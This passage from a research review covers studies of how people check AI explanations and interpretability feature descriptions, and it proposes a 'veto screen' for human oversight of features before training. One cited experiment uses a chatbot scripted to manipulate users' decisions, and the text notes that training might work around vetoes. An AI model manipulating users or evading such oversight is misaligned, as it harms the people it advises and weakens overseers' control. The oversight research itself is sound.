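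In one forcing design, people answered before they saw the AI's suggestion and could then change their answer. Another delayed the suggestion by 30 seconds, and a third showed it only if people clicked a button. Two ordinary designs showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

| Measure | No AI | Ordinary designs | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
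| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |

Forcing undid a little under half of the harm from wrong advice, but it did not improve accuracy overall. Judging from the averages, people chose the right ingredient about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it when the AI was right. A quarter of the suggestions were wrong, and the gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Vasconcelos and colleagues also point out that forcing makes people rely less on correct advice. If less than a quarter of the descriptions on a veto screen are wrong, forcing could cause more mistakes than it prevents. It might still be worthwhile if accepting a harmful feature does much more damage than vetoing a useful one.

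The three forcing designs did not differ reliably, so the experiment is not evidence that answering first works better than waiting half a minute.

People found the forcing designs more complex and were slightly less keen to use them, at 3.62 on a five-point scale against 3.78 for the ordinary designs, though that difference could be chance. People who liked or trusted a design more also tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong. A developer who chose the interface with the best ratings could therefore easily end up with the one where people miss the most AI errors.

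Buçinca and colleagues also report that forcing mainly helped people who enjoy demanding thought, but this depends on the measure. On the full task, which included choosing the best replacement, these people went from 2% to 11% correct when the AI was wrong, while the others went from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups improved about equally at finding the right ingredient, from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%.

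Later results are less encouraging. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which 373 participants made decisions about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias caused by an AI's recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy thinking hard.

Their own experiment, with the chatbot scripted to manipulate people, compared a plain warning with one that also required a written response. Without any warning, participants followed 71.7% of the manipulative recommendations. A plain warning at the moment of manipulation reduced this to 53.7%. Participants who also had to write a response followed 63.0%, which was not reliably different from either of the other figures. Requiring a response therefore had no demonstrated benefit, although with about 30 people per group the experiment could have missed a modest one. The plain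 warning changed what people did but did not make them better at pointing out the manipulation.

Partial explanations are a milder form of forcing. They show only part of an AI's solution, so people have to work out the rest. According to Poonsiriwong and colleagues, people in an earlier experiment relied less on wrong answers when they saw partial solutions than when they saw no explanation, and least when they saw complete solutions. This result fits the maze experiments, in which people caught mistakes when checking was easy. Hiding half of the evidence about a feature would make checking harder.

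*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023) raises a more basic objection. Forcing designs still center on the machine's recommendation, because they explain no other answer. Reviewers who guess what a feature responds to, and then see one description with evidence chosen to support it, get little help in choosing between their guess and the description. The paper's alternative, evaluative AI, gives evidence for and against each possible answer. For the feature that Delphi's explainer might describe as "buffers", a screen could list "things that separate or protect" and "words beginning with buff", each with the excerpts that fit it and those that do not. This is still a proposal for features.

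### Putting the evidence in the same window

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) tried to make an AI's verdicts easier to check. They had 208 crowd workers judge its verdicts on eight factual claims, such as whether a windmill can ever produce as much energy as it took to build. Participants could open the two documents behind each verdict without leaving the page, and then chose either to use the verdict or to ask for more research.

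One group saw an explanation of the verdict, and a second saw an explanation of why the AI was more or less certain, based on where the documents agreed or conflicted. The third saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage.

| Explanation | Used the verdict when it was right | Used the verdict when it was wrong | Participants who opened every document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Of the verdict | 76% | 39% | 57% |
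| Of the uncertainty | 71% | 32% | 55% |
| None | 73% | 36% | 83% |

The type of explanation did not reliably change how often people used the AI's verdicts, but people without a written explanation were much more likely to open every document. This suggests that the others read the explanation instead of some of the documents. People could similarly read a feature description instead of some of the excerpts beside it.

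Participants opened far more evidence than people did in earlier experiments, where only 10–28% clicked links to outside sources. But every group in this experiment had the documents, so it could not measure how much the documents reduced overreliance. Participants could also ask for more research without having to do it, whereas a reviewer with 200 features to judge would be under more pressure to decide.

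The evidence also influenced people in ways it should not have. Warren and colleagues had removed the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics in a document as a sign that it was reliable. A detection score of 0.95 beside a feature description might similarly make the description seem more reliable.

Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which includes this experiment, distinguishes three qualities of an explanation: whether people find it understandable, whether it helps them reach their goal, and whether it reflects what the model did. A feature description can be understandable without reflecting what the model did, so the evidence beside it should cover the feature's effects as well as the excerpts that activate it.

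### Descriptions in a structured language

Another way to reduce the work is to write descriptions that are harder to misread. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, replace ordinary sentences with a small formal language. The name comes from regular expressions, the patterns that programmers use to search text. The language has three basic elements:

- A symbol matches an exact string, such as "color".
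- A lexeme matches the forms of a word, such as "color", "colors" and "coloring".
- A field matches a category of meaning, so the field "color" covers "red" and "blue".

A description can put these elements in sequence, offer alternatives, make an element optional or limit the pattern to a context. One feature responds to times of day followed by "p.m.". Its description is:

`[:field time:][:symbol p.m.:]`

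The ordinary description mentioned a time reference in the "p.m." format. One person read this as any time in the evening and left out "p.m.", which the feature requires.

To test whether the language helps people, Boggust and colleagues recruited 24 AI experts from their own institution and chose 12 features from GPT-2 that had accurate descriptions in both forms. The experts read a description and wrote three phrases that should activate the feature and one near miss that should not. Their score was:

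score = highest activation on the three phrases − activation on the near miss

A high score means the person understood where the pattern begins and ends. That understanding is closer to what a veto requires than the ability to choose between two texts.

The structured descriptions did as well as or better than the ordinary ones on nine of the 12 features, which is weak evidence of an advantage. If the two forms were equally good, the structured descriptions would still come out ahead on at least nine features about 7% of the time, and some of the nine may be ties. The test also left out features whose descriptions were wrong, so it measured how well people understand accurate descriptions, not whether they notice wrong ones.

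An ordinary description of a feature for "expected to" added that the phrase indicates anticipation or prediction, so one expert wrote a sentence about the phrase's meaning as a near miss, and it strongly activated the feature. The structured description left out this detail. But structured descriptions could also mislead people by being too brief. For a feature that responds to days of the week inside full sentences, the structured description named only the days, and many experts wrote single words such as "Monday", which barely activated the feature.

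The structured descriptions scored about as well as ordinary ones on automatic tests and were shorter, with a median of 41 characters against 55 and 139 for two common methods. They were also more consistent: when the explainer was given different samples of a feature's examples, it produced the same structured description 34% of the time, compared with 12% and 0% for the two common methods. Consistency makes it easier to find features that have the same function, but it could also lead to different features getting the same description, which is the problem McCann measured.

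The language can expose some mixed features. In the description `[:field clothing:]|[:field Ernest:]`, the vertical bar means "or", so a reader can see that the feature combines unrelated things. For heavily mixed features, though, the explainer produces long, unusable lists. The language also works best for patterns in words. A developer who wants to veto flattery would get something like a field called "flattery", which is no more precise than the plain word.

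### Trying the feature out

*ConceptViz* lets people test a description themselves. A user searches for a concept and picks a feature from a map of related ones. They can then type in text to see whether it activates the feature, and strengthen or weaken the feature to see how the model's output changes.

The software's most useful view for catching a wrong description is a grid of example texts, ranked both by how strongly they activate the feature and by how close their meaning is to the description. If the description is good, the two rankings should roughly agree. A text that ranks high on activation but low on similarity suggests the description has left something out. The reverse suggests it is too broad.

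In one demonstration, an expert examined a feature described as "references to plants and plant-related topics". One text that activated it strongly used "plant" to mean a factory, so the description fit it poorly. The expert also compared two features that both seemed to concern heroes. He or she typed in names and found that one feature responded to Harry Potter but not to Hercules or Sun Wukong, the Monkey King of Chinese legend, so it apparently represents characters from entertainment franchises.

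Each test takes seconds, which makes checking much faster. However, the study with 12 computer science students does not show that the checks lead to better judgements. The students spent 20 minutes looking for a feature related to negative emotions and another 20 exploring freely, then rated each part of the tool between 4.4 and 4.6 out of 5 on average. The reported results are ratings and comments, with no measure of whether the students interpreted the features correctly and no comparison with a simpler screen.

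*Designing Intuitive Interfaces for Feature Steering of LLMs*, presented at the IASDR design research conference in 2025, adapts steering for people without technical training. Its designers thought existing tools overwhelm users with choices, so they built a simpler set of controls for Llama 3.1 8B, using a Goodfire service. The interface shows the model's responses side by side so users can see the effect of a change. In user testing, they found that lay people got the most value from creating personas for particular purposes.

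Side-by-side answers would suit a veto screen because a lay reviewer can judge two answers without understanding activations. The comparison should show the effect of removing the feature, not strengthening it, on several prompts that normally activate it. Reviewers still could not use the comparison to predict how training might work around the veto.

### Sending experts to the doubtful features

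Testing every feature this way would take too long. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026) describes a system that helps experts decide which features to examine. It collects descriptions from three explainers, Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and gives each description three automatic scores. Llama produces two of the scores, and the third compares the description's meaning with the texts.

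The system splits the descriptions into phrases, groups phrases with similar meanings, and calculates how far the explainers agree:

agreement = ⅓ × Σₖ wₖ(eₖ − 1) / 2

Here eₖ is the number of explainers that contributed to group k, and wₖ is the total weight of the group's phrases. Each explainer has a weight of 1, divided equally among its phrases. If all three give the same description, the agreement is 1. If two agree and the third differs, it is 0.33. Agreement does not prove accuracy, because all three explainers could call the Dart feature "coding", which is too broad, and still score 1.

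Experts use this evidence to place each feature in one of five categories. "Well-explained" means the descriptions fit the feature. "Missed syntax" means they left out a pattern in the wording, such as a shared prefix, and "missed context" means they left out a topic or tone. "Noisy activation" means the feature has no coherent pattern to describe. "Incoherent splitting" means two features divide a concept arbitrarily. In one pair, the first feature responds to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", except for "state", which activates the second. Each feature's description looked correct on its own.

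Three interpretability researchers used the system on all 16,384 features of an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. Each spent about two hours and gave final categories to between 85 and 106 features by hand. A classifier trained on these choices labelled the rest.

| Category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-explained | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Noisy activation | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
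| Missed syntax | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Incoherent splitting | 57 | 18 | 42 |

All three sets of labels put about half of the features in the well-explained category and nearly all the others in the noisy one. If the labels are right, better explainers would not help with most of the failures, because those features have no clear pattern to describe. On a veto screen, the best description of such a feature would be a warning that it has no clear pattern.

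These totals are much less certain than they look, because the classifier supplied more than 99% of the labels. Kim and colleagues compared the labels with a reference set of 233 features, which one of the researchers had labelled with help from Claude Opus 4.8. The experts' labels had a macro F1 of 0.60 to 0.65, compared with 0.23 to 0.29 for the classifier's. The reference set contained many difficult features, so the classifier probably did better on features outside it. The reference labels are also only one researcher's interpretation.

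Human checking still caught noisy features that the automatic scores missed. A version that relied only on those scores labelled 58% of the noisy features as well-explained and identified 10% as noisy. In the experts' sessions, 67–87% were identified as noisy, counting the classifier's labels. The experts' sessions were stricter in general, and also led to more rejections of features that the reference set counted as well-explained.

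Combining the three experts' work raised macro F1 from about 0.4 for each expert alone to 0.62. Most of the gain came from having more labels made by hand. Replacing the classifier's labels with an expert's produced a net gain of 158 correct labels, while majority voting added nine. But only 33 features had labels from more than one expert, so voting could affect few labels.

The order in which the experts saw the evidence may also have mattered. Two of them studied the examples before reading the explainers' shared phrases. The third read the phrases first and later changed three labels to "well-explained". Kim and colleagues attribute this to anchoring and recommend showing the evidence first, but it is hard to be sure from one person and three features. In one of these cases, the expert had been looking for the idea of something missing and, on closer inspection, found it in phrases such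 as "citation omitted", so that change seems like a reasonable correction.

The system first shows experts typical features, then those the classifier labels with low confidence, and finally those on which several classifiers disagree. This saves time but can miss errors that every model makes with high confidence. One expert suggested adding a random sample of the features labeled with high confidence, and a veto screen would also need such a sample.

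### What control does to trust

Letting people veto a feature may change how they feel about a model, whether or not the veto works. *No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments on this, each with 180 crowd workers. Participants watched a classifier sort 20 emails into hockey and baseball. Half saw the three most influential words in each email. Some could correct the classifier's answers, some could tell it which words mattered, and the rest could give no feedback.

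In the experiment with a poor classifier, which was right 76.5% of the time, explanations made people more frustrated and less trusting, while being able to give feedback made them less frustrated and more trusting. The classifier did not change while they were using it, but the researchers had told participants that it would learn from their feedback afterwards, so their trust was partly a reasonable expectation. Even so, 53% of those who had given no feedback thought it would now correctly classify an email it had previously got wrong.

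Participants reported little frustration with a classifier that was right 94.4% of the time, regardless of what they saw. Asking people which words mattered without showing them an explanation made them trust the classifier less than not asking for any feedback. A screen that asks for detailed choices should therefore probably show what the model currently does.

Explanations did help people judge the classifiers as a whole. Of the people who saw explanations, 81% said the poor classifier was not good enough, compared with 26% of those who did not see them. For the good classifier, 80% of people with explanations said it was good enough, compared with 65% without. Seeing the words a model relies on can evidently help people judge its overall quality, even if explanations often fail to reveal individual mistakes.

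After the experiment, Smith-Renner and colleagues applied the feedback to the poor classifier. Accuracy on other emails rose to 83.6% with people's corrections and 86.2% with their chosen words. The classifier had learned from only 16 emails, so people had a lot to add. The improvement was about the same whether or not people had seen explanations.

Users' trust in the finished model is therefore a bad measure of whether a veto screen works. People who have vetoed 20 features may trust the model more, but they would have the same reason to trust it if it had still learned everything they tried to veto.

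### A veto screen that combines these ideas

The following design is a proposal. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and some of its parts have much better support than others.

1. The reviewer first sees about ten excerpts from the feature's full range of activity, some similar texts that leave it inactive, and answers the model gives with and without it. The reviewer then makes a provisional choice.
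2. The description appears, covering both what activates the feature and what it changes in the output. The reviewer can type in text to test it, and can revise the choice.
3. The final options are "accept", "veto" and "unsure", and each takes one click.
4. Some of the features are planted, meaning that the developer already knows the right answer.
5. At least three people judge each feature, working from different excerpts.
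6. The developer tries the vetoes in a small training run and tests the result on held-out data, which played no part in the training or the choices, before using them in the full run.

The forcing experiment gives some support for showing the examples first, as does the finding that people read more evidence when they had no written explanation. Forcing failed elsewhere, which is a reason to keep the step short.

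Kim and colleagues included an "unsure" button in their system, but the classifier eventually assigned features marked unsure to a category anyway. A veto screen should instead send them to someone with more time or expertise, so that software doesn't make the difficult decisions. The developer also has to decide in advance what happens to a feature nobody can judge, and the safer choice depends on whether the feature might be harmful or merely useless.

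Planted features would show whether reviewers notice wrong descriptions, which ratings and agreement cannot. Some could have a deliberately wrong description, such as "coding" for the Dart feature. Others could come from a trait that researchers have added to the training data, such as mentions of goblins. The planted features need to be as subtle as real faults, and some should sound harmless when they are not. Twenty would be too few to grade an individual, because a reviewer who got 12 right could plausibly have a true rate from 36% to 81%. Pooling many reviewers' answers would give a better estimate for the screen itself.

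Using several judges doesn't help if they all make the same mistake, as the crowd workers did when they voted on word clouds. Giving each judge different excerpts should reduce this problem. Suppose that 10% of a feature's excerpts reveal a second meaning, and that anyone who sees one notices it. A judge with ten random excerpts has a 65% chance of finding the second meaning, and two more judges with the same excerpts add nothing. If three judges see different excerpts, the chance that at least one finds it is 96%. A majority would find it only 72% of the time, so one well-founded objection should be enough for the feature to be reviewed again.

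For the trial run, the developer trains one small model with the vetoes and another without them, then compares their answers to new prompts. Reviewers should not see the results until their choices are final, so that they cannot overfit their choices to this test. The developer would need about 430 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a statistically significant fall in an unwanted behaviour from 10% to 5% of answers. Differences between training runs could raise that number, and a small model may not respond to a veto in the same way as a large one.

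All this takes much longer than reading descriptions. Experts using Kim and colleagues' system took 45 to 56 seconds per feature to decide whether its descriptions were adequate. One person could read 50 descriptions in about eight minutes, at ten seconds each. Three people each judging 50 real features and 20 planted ones, at one minute per feature, would need three and a half hours in total. Lay reviewers would probably need longer, and the trial run would also take computing time.
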